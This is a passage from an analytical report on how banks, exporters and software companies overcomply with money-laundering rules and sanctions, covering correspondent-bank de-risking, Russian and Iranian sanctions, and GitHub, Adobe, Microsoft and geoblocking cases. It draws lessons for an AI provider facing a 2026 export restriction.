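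Congress had ordered Treasury to study the problem. Treasury's 2023 strategy named profitability as the "primary factor" in banks' decisions, itself "influenced by a range of factors", as quoted in Compliance Chief 360's *Treasury Issues ‘De-Risking Strategy’*. The law firm Davis Polk thought Treasury had played down the government's part in driving banks away from risky customers (Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) also criticized the strategy's account of the causes. But Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* described the strategy as a clear change, because Treasury had previously attributed de-risking mostly to market forces unrelated to government policy.

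Profit and regulation are often compatible explanations, though much of this argument treats them as rivals. The £5,000 relationship is unprofitable because of a £7,000 check that the bank makes because of the rules, so the bank can truthfully tell a survey that it left for commercial reasons. If the relationship had brought in only £2,000, less than its basic running cost, the bank would have had reason to leave under any rules. Measuring the effect of the rules therefore requires knowing how many relationships would have been profitable without the extra checks, which neither the surveys nor the country figures show.

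Borchert and colleagues conclude from the respondent banks' answers that the cost of compliance, rather than weaker demand, caused the decline. They are probably right about much of the decline, but their conclusion doesn't establish how many of the lost relationships were too risky to keep.

### The dispute up to 2026

In the United States, the debate has since shifted towards domestic customers. President Trump's order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, signed on 7 August 2025, concerns people and businesses that banks turn away because of their politics, religion or lawful trade. It told regulators to stop using "reputation risk" in their guidance, because a supervisor could fault a bank merely for having an unpopular customer. It also told regulators to look for banks that had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking" and to penalise those banks where appropriate.

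Under the order, a bank that wrongly refuses a customer could face a penalty as well as lose the customer's revenue. But banks can still be fined for money laundering, so a bank unsure about a small money transfer company still has good reason to refuse it, as long as the bank can give the cost of checking as its reason rather than the owner's opinions. The order also does little to help a bank in the Pacific that has lost its dollar account in New York.

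Pacific governments still describe the problem as urgent. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls the number of correspondents "unsustainably low", and the Forum was using World Bank money to hire a provider for banks that lose access to a major currency. Komai (2026) reports that in May 2026 an Asian Development Bank official called the withdrawal of correspondents a growing structural challenge for small island economies. These organisations are seeking or supplying help, but their views fit the steep losses in the figures up to 2022.

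Banks in rich countries also refuse customers. Finland's financial regulator surveyed ten banks in March 2025 and found that they had turned down around 11% of companies' applications for accounts in 2024, a sharp increase. Vixio notes that some of these refusals were unrelated to money laundering.

### How much of this applies to AI providers?

A correspondent bank, like an AI company that sells through an API, depends on its customers to check their own users and may be punished when those checks fail. A New York bank deals with a Croatian bank, not with the furniture maker that banks there, much as Anthropic deals with a software company and not with the people using its product. The banking evidence suggests that providers in this position drop small customers whose own users are hard to check, even when those customers have done nothing wrong.

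Banks, however, know who their direct customers are, because the law has long required them to collect names, addresses and company documents. They overcomply because it is expensive to work out whether a customer they can name is a criminal. Anthropic's problem in June was more basic, since it didn't know which of its users were foreign. De-risking is therefore weak evidence of how many lawful users an AI company would keep if it could check nationality cheaply. But it gives a reason to doubt that identity checks alone would end overcompliance. If an order required a provider to judge what its users intended, the provider would face much the same difficulty as banks, even if it had every user's passport.

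Switching providers should also be easier under the June order than it was for the Croatian exporters, because the order applied to a single AI company and its rivals could still serve anyone who left. Although thousands of banks compete for customers, most of the large ones faced the same money-laundering rules and the same threat of American prosecution, so a respondent dropped by one correspondent often struggled to find another. An order covering every American closed model would be closer to the banking case. More users might then give up, as many exporters did, and those who carried on would have fewer well-guarded services to choose from.

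The two restrictions also differed in speed. Correspondent banks withdrew over a decade, and some of the harm to exporters took years to appear. Firms that lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks could postpone work. The 57% fall in exports after four years can't be used to estimate the effects of a short shutdown, but it suggests that a long one could do serious harm, especially to small firms with no alternative.

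Finally, payments are much easier to trace than the use of an AI model. A bank transfer has a sender, a recipient and an amount, and most transfers between countries pass through one messaging network, SWIFT. Even with those records, economists could not establish how much money moved into cash and informal transfers. AI companies keep separate logs and have no shared network. Anthropic can count the requests it stops receiving, but if a former customer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no outside company has a record of the customer's requests.

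## What does overcompliance with sanctions show?

Many firms have given up lawful trade with sanctioned countries as well as the trade that sanctions ban, but it is hard to tell how much of the lawful trade they gave up out of caution. Sanctions look easier to obey than money-laundering rules, which leave a bank to guess which of its customers might be criminals. Governments publish the names of many of the people and companies they want to cut off, and often exempt food and medicine, so a firm that can look up a name should be able to keep trading with everyone else.

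### How American sanctions reach a foreign company

Suppose a Danish company sells bandages to a hospital in Tehran. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people, companies and banks that Americans may not deal with. The Danish company isn't American, but if the hospital pays in dollars, the money will probably pass through a bank in New York. *Secondary sanctions, civil and criminal penalties for circumvention of sanctions regimes* (Douhan, 2022) explains that the US government claims authority over a foreign transaction if it involves an intermediary in the United States or a payment system under American control. Alena Douhan wrote this as the UN Human Rights Council's special rapporteur (an independent expert) on unilateral sanctions.

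The US government can also impose secondary sanctions, which punish a foreign company for dealing with a sanctioned party even if no American took part. The company may lose access to American customers, banks and dollars, so most European exporters would rather give up their business with Iran.

The bandages are probably exempt. Human Rights Watch's *Maximum Pressure* (2019) describes OFAC's general licences for food, medicines and basic medical supplies going to Iran. A general licence is a published permission for anyone to carry out a stated class of otherwise restricted transactions. Treasury guidance from 2013 added that foreign companies could finance such sales as long as no listed person or bank took part. So the Danish company still has to check the hospital and its bank. If the bank is on the list, the company may sell the bandages but can't accept payment through it. Some medical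 devices also needed an individual licence. OFAC granted 499 of the 1,246 that American applicants requested for medical equipment between October 2014 and September 2016.

In 2014, BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for moving more than $8.8 billion through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under sanctions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, 13 employees, including the group chief operating officer, also had to leave the bank. For a year, the bank could not clear dollar payments through New York for the parts of its business most involved.

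BNP knowingly broke the law. It removed clients' names from payment messages and continued after its own lawyers had told it the payments were illegal. A bank that misjudged one payment for bandages would face a far smaller penalty. But BNP's penalty was about as large as the sum it had moved, and a bank keeps only a small fee from each payment. If a bank earns $500 for handling a $100,000 payment and would forfeit the full $100,000 for a violation, the payment is worth handling only when the chance of a violation is below 1 in 200.

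### Lawful exports that stopped

In 2014, 37 countries, including the United States, Japan and all EU members, sanctioned Russia over Crimea and the war in eastern Ukraine. They began with travel bans and asset freezes on named people and institutions. In the summer they restricted five large Russian banks' access to Western finance and banned exports of arms, goods with military uses and some oil equipment. Russia responded in August with an embargo on many Western foods.

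In *Friendly fire*, Crozet and Hinz (2020) estimated that by the end of 2015 the sanctioning countries had lost $42 billion of exports, or 0.3% of their total, and Russia had lost $53 billion, or 7.4%. Most of the Western loss was in goods that Russia had not embargoed. An earlier draft (Crozet and Hinz, 2017), with slightly different totals, put the embargoed goods at only 9% of the loss. The draft also left out the arms, oil equipment and other goods that Western governments had restricted, so most of the lost trade was in products that neither side had banned.

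Crozet and Hinz used monthly data for 78 countries to estimate what exports would have been without the dispute. Their model predicts trade between two countries from how much each one sells and buys overall and from the usual barriers between them. Accounting for overall trade matters because Russia had an economic crisis at the same time and bought less from almost every country. Its imports from countries outside the dispute dropped sharply in early 2015, and the model reproduces that drop, so the $42 billion estimate should not include it.

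A firm-level analysis used customs records from 5,746 French firms. It compared each firm's exports of a product to Russia with its exports of the same product to 15 other European countries. The table shows the results for goods that Russia had not embargoed.

| Period | Sanctions in force | Fall in value of exports to Russia | Fall in the chance of exporting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 to February 2014 | None | 13.9% | 8.2% |
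| March to July 2014 | Travel bans and asset freezes | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| August to December 2014 | Financial and trade restrictions as well | 21.7% | 15.4% |

French exports had already fallen by 13.9% before any government imposed sanctions, so overcompliance can't have caused those first losses. If the conflict alone kept reducing exports by that much, the sanctions explain only about 8 percentage points of the later 21.7% fall. That estimate could be too high, because the war got much worse over the summer.

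Crozet and Hinz concluded that exporters found it harder to make sure they would be paid. Products that depend heavily on letters of credit, which are bank guarantees that an exporter will be paid, suffered more than other exports. (No data existed on French firms' use of these guarantees, so they used Turkish exporters of the same products as a guide.) They also tested whether Russian shoppers had boycotted Western products, but consumer goods and famous French luxury brands, which a boycott should have hurt most, did no worse than other exports. Banks seem to have been unsure of the law. In December 2014 the European Commission responded to questions with a note confirming that Europeans could still process payments and issue letters of credit for the sanctioned entities.

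If an exporter stops selling because no bank will guarantee payment, the exporter isn't overcomplying, but its bank may be if the law allows the guarantee. Alternatively, the Russian bank on the other side may have become too weak to trust, which is roughly what the financial sanctions were meant to achieve. Crozet and Hinz can't separate these two explanations, so their figure for lost lawful trade is better read as an upper limit on overcompliance than as a measure of it.

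The French results also do not support the theory's prediction that providers drop small customers first. Large exporters coped slightly better than small ones before the sanctions, but this advantage disappeared once the sanctions began.

WITA's *Making Sanctions Bite*, a column on the same episode, gives more weight to falling demand. It notes that Russia's imports of the restricted goods fell even from exporters that the restrictions did not cover, which is a good reason not to blame sanctions for every lost sale. But the column looks at goods that either side had restricted, so it doesn't explain why French firms sold less of everything else.

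### German banks and their branches abroad

Researchers can rule out falling demand more convincingly when two lenders serve the same country and only one of them pulls back. Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch (2018), in *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, made this comparison using the monthly reports that German banks file with their central bank. The reports list each bank's foreign assets, mostly loans, by country, and cover the bank's branches and subsidiaries abroad separately.

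Across eleven sanctions episodes between 2002 and 2015, banks in Germany cut their assets in the sanctioned country by 38%, while the same groups' affiliates outside Germany made no significant change on average. If borrowers in the sanctioned country had wanted less credit, the affiliates should have lent less too. The gap between the banks and the affiliates hardly changed when the researchers compared lenders to the same country in the same month, so it came mainly from the banks rather than from lower demand by borrowers.

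In the published version of their article, Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023) reported that the foreign affiliates had increased their lending. Lending rose in countries that had not imposed the sanctions, and also in countries that had imposed them but had weak institutions and anti-crime policies. So some business moved within the same banking group to places with less oversight. This is more direct evidence of displacement than anyone has found for correspondent banks.

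The amounts seem to have been small. In the 2018 draft, affiliates in countries outside the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, raised their positions by 66%, but they held only 2.6% of all foreign affiliates' positions in sanctioned countries. If banks in Germany had €100 million in a sanctioned country and their foreign affiliates had €50 million, affiliates outside the task force's member countries would hold €1.3 million of that €50 million. The banks would withdraw €38 million, and these lightly supervised affiliates would add less than €1 million, a displacement rate of about 2%. Other countries' banks may have replaced more of what German banks withdrew, but German reports don't cover them.

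The 38% cut also doesn't show how much the banks overcomplied, because the reports don't name the borrowers. If listed borrowers owed €20 million of the €100 million, the banks could lawfully have kept at least €18 million of the €38 million they cut. If they owed €40 million, the banks may have done only what the law required. Efing and colleagues suggest that the groups moved lawful business to affiliates to avoid paperwork at home. That would be fairly harmless displacement, but the same figures could include loans to listed borrowers that a stricter supervisor would have stopped.

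The draft also found that when the EU imposed sanctions alone, affiliates outside both the EU and the task force lent more, but under UN sanctions an affiliate's location made no clear difference. Wider participation may therefore reduce displacement, though the 2023 article finds that lending can shift even under universal sanctions if some countries enforce them poorly.

### Exempt medicines that Iran could not buy

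Medicines are a better test of overcompliance than French exports or German loans, because governments explicitly allow companies to sell them. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and by November the United States had restored all the sanctions it had lifted under the deal, but it kept the exemptions for medicines.

Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, found that companies and banks withdrew anyway. Roquette, a French maker of starch for medicines, told its Iranian customers that it would stop all sales because ignoring the American decision could hurt its business in the United States. The German branch of JRS Pharma wrote that its banks would no longer accept any payment linked to Iran, so the company itself may have been willing to sell.

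Any firm involved in a lawful sale of medicine to a sanctioned country can stop it by refusing to take part. Suppose a sale requires a manufacturer, two banks, an insurer, a shipping company and a supplier of ingredients, and each refuses a tenth of the lawful business it is offered. If they decide independently, only 53% of sales go through. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI service that reaches its users through a developer, a cloud company and a software firm, if each decided independently whom to refuse.

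Douhan describes one such failure, in which the Swedish company Mölnlycke stopped all exports to Iran after failing to find a bank that would handle the payments. Those exports included special bandages for epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister and tear. The account comes from an Iranian legal organisation, but Human Rights Watch separately found evidence that a European company had refused to sell these bandages because of sanctions.

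A sanctions lawyer in Britain told Human Rights Watch that banks routinely blocked lawful payments to Iran and often released them when she threatened to sue. She is a single anonymous source, and her work for clients may bias her account. Still, a bank would be unlikely to release a payment it believed was illegal, and a lawsuit makes it expensive to refuse a lawful customer.

Legal advice alone did not help. The Norwegian Refugee Council, which works with Afghan refugees in Iran, searched for a year for a bank to transfer donors' money. Its head, Jan Egeland, said it had spent hundreds of thousands of euros on legal advice showing that the transfers were lawful. A bank has little reason to rely on a charity's lawyers when only OFAC can promise not to punish it. Egeland also complained that nobody would tell him how to do the work without his staff breaking the rules.

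Some Iranian importers turned to informal broker networks, known as hawala, even for transactions that OFAC had authorised. Others bought poorer substitutes. One European supplier cancelled a contract for the lactose used in tablets because banks refused the payments, and the Iranian companies then bought lower-quality lactose elsewhere. Patients reported side effects from substitute medicines, but Human Rights Watch could not verify the reports.

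### How reliable is the humanitarian evidence?

Human Rights Watch could not investigate inside Iran because the authorities never answered its request to visit. It relied on interviews with 27 medical workers, importers, lawyers and other specialists, and on documents and trade data. It also wrote to 27 companies that had sold medical products in Iran, but none gave it any information. Iran's foreign minister posted the letters from Roquette and JRS Pharma online, and he presumably chose ones that helped his case.

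The shortages also had causes other than sanctions. The Iranian currency had collapsed, prices were rising by about 30% a year, and Iranian newspapers reported that well-connected companies had misused the cheap dollars the government set aside for essential imports. Human Rights Watch says only that the sanctions had "almost certainly contributed" to the shortages, which seems right.

Not every refusal was overcompliance. Most of Iran's big banks were already on OFAC's sanctions list when, in September 2019, the US Treasury used its counterterrorism powers to sanction Iran's central bank too. Brian O'Toole, a former OFAC official, wrote that humanitarian trade could no longer involve the central bank. Iran's drug importers said South Korean banks cut them off within weeks. If a payment had to go through the central bank, a bank that refused it was obeying the law. Medicine was still formally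 exempt from sanctions, but the Treasury had closed the main way to pay for it.

Douhan's evidence has attracted much harsher criticism. Only six governments answered her request for submissions, all of them under sanctions: Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe. A 2024 article in Just Security points out that Iran, on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, sponsored the resolution that created her post. It also accuses her of making broad claims with few facts in her findings on China. UN Watch's *UN Rights Envoy Received $200,000 From China While Acting for Beijing* (2022) adds that she turned down appeals to meet dissidents during her visit to Iran.

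These are good reasons to distrust her overall picture, particularly her view that overcompliance endangers human rights worldwide, but weaker reasons to dismiss her individual cases, some of which don't depend on claims by a sanctioned government. For example, in March 2022 the Swedish arm of the postal company PostNord suspended all mail to and from Russia and Belarus, citing EU sanctions, while postal services in other EU countries continued. They were all under the same sanctions, so either PostNord was doing more than the sanctions required or the others were breaking the law.

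Sanctioning governments mostly reply that they have exempted humanitarian goods. The US Treasury said this in its 2013 guidance, but it had not answered Human Rights Watch's questions about the restored sanctions when the group published its report. UN Geneva's *Special Rapporteur on the Negative Impact of Unilateral Coercive Measures Says Guiding* (2022) summarises the Human Rights Council's debate on Douhan's report. Iran's delegate said the humanitarian exception existed only on paper, and one speaker objected that the council was the wrong place to discuss such sanctions.

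Officials disagree about whether overcompliance is a problem. According to Douhan, the Swiss economics ministry said banks were free to go beyond the legal minimum for reasons of risk and reputation. In 2022, an EU official worried that European banks were turning away unsanctioned Russians living in the EU.

### Did the caution outlast the sanctions?

In January 2016, under the nuclear agreement with Iran, the EU lifted its nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions, and the United States stopped threatening foreign banks over most business with the country. Iran's oil exports soon recovered almost to their 2011 level. But large international banks that had worked in Iran before the sanctions declined to return, according to Douhan. Human Rights Watch attributes the banks' slowness to uncertainty about the remaining American sanctions, which covered terrorism and human rights. The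 difference fits the theory, because oil traders stood to earn a lot from returning and a bank handling small payments did not.

The banks that never came back stayed cautious until at least May 2018, when Trump withdrew from the agreement. The banks that had returned then began to leave again, so nobody found out how long the others would have stayed away.

Staying away also turned out to be prudent. Suppose a bank would have spent $6 million on staff and checks to reopen its Iranian business, and earned $2 million a year from it. It would have needed three years to recover the money, but all the American sanctions were back before then. A bank that expects a ban to return may refuse lawful business even if it understands the current rules perfectly, and guidance about those rules will not change its mind. Anthropic's customers had a similar reason for caution after 1 July, because Lutnick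 had reserved the right to restore the licence requirement.

Syria is a more recent test. After visiting in late 2022, Douhan concluded in *Visit to the Syrian Arab Republic* (2023) that sanctions and several forms of overcompliance were doing serious harm there. In May 2025 the United States issued a general licence for most dealings with Syria, and Trump ended the main sanctions programme from 1 July. Congress waited until December to repeal the Caesar Act, a 2019 law that threatened foreign firms with secondary sanctions.

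Because the relief came in stages, when a bank returned would help show what had kept it away. A bank that came back after the general licence probably just needed permission. One that waited for the repeal was more likely worried that the sanctions would return, since a president can withdraw a licence much more easily than Congress can pass a new law. If banks stayed away even after December, the state of Syria's own banks would be a more likely reason than American law. The studies of lost trade and lending discussed here all predate the relief, so they can't show which of these happened.

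### Is vagueness useful?

Some governments may not want to prevent overcompliance. Douhan suggests that states sometimes write narrow sanctions because they expect companies to go further, and cites a witness at a 2022 British parliamentary hearing on Russia. The government then gets a broad boycott but has to justify only a short list of names.

There is a serious case for this. A government can't identify every company that helps an enemy, and a precise rule shows people how to get round it. If the rule covers companies in which a listed person owns at least half, that person can sell down to 49%. A bank that is unsure where the limit lies will investigate the 49% company more closely, at its own expense, or refuse it. Crozet and Hinz's estimates give the argument some support. The sanctioning countries lost nearly 80 cents of exports for every dollar that Russia lost, but Russia's loss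 was about 25 times larger as a share of total exports. A government trying to weaken Russia's economy could reasonably accept that.

Those figures include the effects of the war and of Russia's own embargo, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of vagueness. Western countries also bear a cost that doesn't appear in any government's budget. A French machinery maker that loses its Russian customers bears part of that cost, although no one decided that it should.

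Vagueness also makes sanctions harder to bargain with. Sanctions are supposed to change a government's behaviour, but they can only do so if the government believes that giving way will bring relief. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the big banks still avoided doing business with it. The next government offered such a deal has reason to value it less. Douhan argues that overcompliance doesn't appear to end sanctions any sooner. She offers little evidence, but Iran's experience gives a reason why it might be true.

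Whether vagueness helps therefore depends on the government's goal. If it wants to damage a whole economy, lost lawful trade adds to the pressure. Lutnick's stated purpose in June was much narrower, to keep two AI models away from foreign military intelligence. Cutting off a dentist in Ohio or the Canadian accountant from Fable 5 put no pressure on any foreign army.

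## What happened when cloud and software services were withdrawn?

Software companies worried about sanctions have often behaved like the banks that avoided Iran, but they can act much faster. A French exporter can refuse to ship the next machine, while a cloud company can also lock customers out of work already stored on its servers. The cloud company may know little about those customers beyond an internet address and a payment card. Anthropic was in much the same position with Fable 5.

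### GitHub left part of its service open

GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, stores programmers' code and lets them share it. The owner of a repository (a project's collection of files) can make it public or keep it private, so that only invited people can see it. US sanctions generally barred American companies from doing business with anyone in Iran, Syria or Crimea. But the Treasury had authorised certain free services for personal communications, according to the GitHub policy that OnMSFT quoted.

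In July 2019 GitHub closed private repositories and paid features to people in those places, and in Cuba and North Korea, but left public repositories open. GeekWire reported that its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company had tried to do "no more than what is required by the law". GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) contrasts this with companies that shut out a sanctioned country completely.

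GitHub restricted people by where they lived, not by nationality, so under its policy an Iranian in Berlin could keep a full account. This rule was much easier to apply than the nationality rule Anthropic faced in June 2026.

TechSpot's *GitHub confirms it has blocked developers in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea* reported that many users lost access without notice. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub Blocks Iran, Syria and Crimea-Based Users* describes Anatoliy Kashkin, a developer in Crimea who feared he could no longer maintain his free game launcher. GitHub let users recover the contents of a private repository by making it public, which was little help to firms with confidential code.

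In January 2021 GitHub obtained a US licence to offer Iranians all its services, free and paid (GitHub, *Advancing developer freedom*, 2021). The company said this had taken more than two years of work. Crimea and Syria stayed restricted while it sought similar licences for them.

*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,743 Iranian developers who had joined GitHub before the restrictions or in the year they began. About two thirds kept contributing throughout, and 34% stopped. Almost 96% of those who stopped came back after GitHub obtained the licence.

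That last figure is much less impressive than it looks, because the study excluded every user who made no contributions in 2022. Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers stop contributing in 2019 and only 100 of them return. The study would drop the 200 who left for good and find that all of the other 100 came back. It would also put the share who stopped at 12.5% instead of 30%.

Fan and colleagues say the developers who carried on found a way around the sanctions, but the researchers couldn't tell how. Many of these developers may simply have used public repositories, which GitHub never closed. If so, leaving the lawful part of the service open kept many users on GitHub, where it could still enforce its rules.

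Developers who wanted to leave had fewer alternatives than they might have expected. A reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN (2019) quoted a warning from GitLab, a rival service, that users in the same countries might lose access once it moved to Google's cloud. GitLab said Google had told it of legal restrictions.

### Adobe announced a complete withdrawal, then reversed it

On 5 August 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13884 to pressure Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In October Adobe, which makes Photoshop, told its Venezuelan customers that it would deactivate their accounts at the end of the month. The company interpreted the order as prohibiting almost all transactions and services between American companies and anyone in Venezuela, according to a statement published by PetaPixel (2019).

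Engadget (2019) noted a debate over whether Adobe had over-interpreted a US sanctions order meant for the Venezuelan government rather than ordinary citizens. The Next Web (2019) could not see why the wording required such a drastic response. Adobe had also said that the order prevented it from giving refunds, but it changed its mind within days. *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions* (Thacker, 2019) reports that the company also decided to keep Behance, its site for displaying artists' work, open to Venezuelans. The order had not changed, so at least part of the original plan probably came from Adobe's own caution.

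By the end of October Adobe had a US licence to provide all its digital media products in Venezuela. It offered subscribers 90 days free and promised that anyone who had lost access would get it back within a week. The licence doesn't prove that Adobe had needed one, because a company can ask for a licence just to be safe, and getting it immediately removes nearly all the risk of a penalty.

Most users had little time to move elsewhere, because Adobe reversed the decision around the date of the planned shutdown. PetaPixel had warned that users would lose any legal way to use Adobe's programs, since the company sold them only by subscription. Unlicensed copies were therefore an obvious alternative, but nobody seems to have measured how many people tried them.

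### Microsoft and two customers it could identify

Microsoft knew who its user was in both of the disputes it faced in 2025. On 18 July the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it. Rediff (2025) reported that Microsoft cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services on 28 July. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for.

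Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that Microsoft had breached its contract. The judge issued notice to Microsoft that Monday, and Microsoft restored all services on Wednesday, before the hearing. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara then dropped the case, so the court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to withdraw the services.

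It is unclear whether EU law required Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and business done there, so they might not have applied to an American company serving an Indian refiner, unless Microsoft used a European subsidiary or data centre. Nayara accused Microsoft of relying solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). When Microsoft restored the services, it said it was in discussions with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

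The EU's sanctions on Nayara stayed in place between Monday and Wednesday. Microsoft may have concluded that it had gone too far, received private reassurance, or decided that an Indian lawsuit was the bigger risk. The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered. Nayara did not mention a replacement service in its statements about the case.

The other dispute concerns Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom Trump sanctioned in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. De Martin (2025) quotes the passage in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*.

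Microsoft has given several accounts. JusticeInfo quotes its president, Brad Smith, as saying that its actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC". Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account. A Microsoft executive later told a British parliamentary committee that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the email. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company then asked the committee to correct the record.

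Smith's denial is about services to the court, so it is compatible with Khan losing his own account. It is still disputed who closed the account and at whose insistence. But American companies are generally barred from serving a sanctioned person, so if Microsoft closed only Khan's account, it probably did what the law required. Cutting off the whole court would have been overcompliance, and Microsoft says it never did that. Khan's move to Proton is a clear example of displacement, though there is no obvious reason to think Proton was less secure.

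### How researchers detect blocking by country

A website can block visitors from a particular country, a practice called geoblocking. Many sites do this through a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that delivers web pages to visitors and lets its customers block a country by changing a setting.

McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *403 Forbidden*, requested about 8,000 popular websites from 177 countries, using a service that sends traffic through home internet connections. Because a refusal is usually shorter than a real page, they looked for responses at least 30% shorter than the longest version of the same page they had received. They grouped similar responses, examined the groups by hand and kept only refusals that clearly gave the visitor's location as the reason. They then requested each suspect page another 20 times and counted a site as blocked if at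 least 80% of all attempts returned such a refusal.

By this strict test, 100 sites blocked at least one country. Syria lost access to 71 of them, Iran to 67, and Sudan and Cuba to 66 each. All four countries were under US sanctions. China and Nigeria came next, losing access to 11 each.

Of the 71 sites blocked in Syria, 44 ran on App Engine, a Google service that other companies use to build websites. Google blocked sanctioned countries across the platform because of how it interpreted US rules. The owners of these sites might therefore have excluded Syrian users without having considered Syria.

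McDonald and colleagues also had Cloudflare's records of which countries its customers blocked. The table shows the share of customers' sites that blocked each country in July 2018.

| Country blocked | Large business customers | Free customers |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 16.5% | 0.10% |
| Iran | 15.6% | 0.09% |
| Syria | 13.7% | 0.02% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 0.19% |
| China | 3.1% | 0.20% |

These records help to separate legal reasons from security ones. North Korea has very few internet users and poses little risk to an ordinary business, so large companies that block it are almost certainly doing so because of sanctions. Free customers block Russia and China most, which looks more like fear of hackers and spam. Free customers could block countries only because Cloudflare had mistakenly enabled the feature for everyone that April, and many had used it within three months.

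Sites may also block regions for other reasons. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues, 2018) found that fraud and the cost of serving some regions were prominent causes of blocking. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues, 2018) found sites that blocked Europeans because of the EU's then-new privacy law.

### How much of the blocking in Cuba was overcompliance?

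Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for every kind of blocking, including failed connections, in *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (2024). In May 2023 they used a home connection in Cuba to test 6,396 sites that worked from the United States and Britain, and 546 of the sites (8.5%) blocked the Cuban connection.

To distinguish blocking by websites from Cuban censorship, the researchers traced how far each failed connection got. If it stopped at the edge of Cuba's network, they attributed the block to the government. If it reached the network around the website's servers, they attributed the block to the site. They found only 14 censored sites, which contradicts what a spokesman for Senator Marco Rubio had told Time magazine, that the Cuban regime was doing the blocking. But they mostly tested globally popular sites, and a list of Cuban opposition sites would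 surely have turned up more censorship.

McDonald and colleagues' count of 66 sites can't be compared directly with the 546 found five years later, because it left out failed connections and ambiguous refusals. Ablove and colleagues counted both, including 347 sites that returned the code "403 Forbidden", which a server may also send when a security filter rejects the visitor's address. Their total therefore probably includes some blocks unrelated to sanctions. Only about 31% of the 546 sites mention complying with the embargo in their published policies, but the share that block because of sanctions could be much higher, since a company can obey sanctions without advertising it. Cuba also has no record of launching large attacks on websites, which makes security a less likely reason for the blocks.

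Some online services offered Cubans far less than the law allowed. Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi (2024) explain in *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* that a general licence for Cuba has covered free online services since 2010 and many paid ones since 2015. In their view, no free website needed to block the whole country. Yet bioRxiv, a free archive of biology papers, blocked all Cubans, as did Zoom, the online course company Udemy, and Hola, whose software helps people get round government censorship.

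Ablove and colleagues found no case in which the US government had punished a company for offering a free online service in Cuba. But a free service earns almost nothing from a Cuban user, so even a tiny expected penalty makes it cheaper to refuse service.

Vague licences made this worse. One covers online courses only up to undergraduate level but doesn't define that level. Oppenheimer and colleagues also argue that by explicitly permitting services that are free to everyone, the government implied it could forbid them later. In May 2024 OFAC explained that companies may rely on what customers tell them in the ordinary course of business. Anthropic had no assurance of this kind in June 2026. The Cuban measurements were made a year before OFAC's guidance, so they can't show whether it persuaded any site to reopen.

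### What did blocked users do?

Ablove and colleagues asked ten Cubans how they coped when online services were blocked. Nine got round the blocks with tools such as VPNs, which send a user's traffic through a computer in another country. Seven knew of no local alternative to the services they had lost. The ten were unusually good with technology, so most Cubans probably had more trouble.

When a Cuban opens Zoom through a VPN, the block has failed and Zoom has the wrong location for that user. This isn't displacement, because the user hasn't moved to another service. One respondent said their VPN made the connection slower and more expensive, and another worried about being caught, because the tool was considered illegal in Cuba.

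Some blocked users end up with less safe services. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) argues that Iranians without access to foreign services have to use domestic ones that the state can monitor and censor. This is most dangerous for dissidents, whom US policy is supposed to help.

The Internet Society says that sanctions also push Iranians towards insecure free VPNs and deprive companies of good security software. It cites a 2023 hack of the Iranian company TAPSI and a 2024 breach of court records. This is plausible, but the two incidents are weak evidence that sanctions were the cause, because hackers also break into companies that can buy any security software.

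### Russia after 2022

Russia should be a better test of displacement because many suppliers left a large market at nearly the same time. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western software firms including Microsoft, Oracle and SAP stopped new sales there. Ablove and colleagues write that Amazon's cloud business and the messaging company Slack also withdrew support as soon as the US announced new sanctions. OFAC then had to clarify that the government still wanted information to flow. GitHub did not apply its Iran restrictions to Russia. Its chief executive at the time promised to protect open collaboration (Dohmke, 2022, *Our response to the war in Ukraine*).

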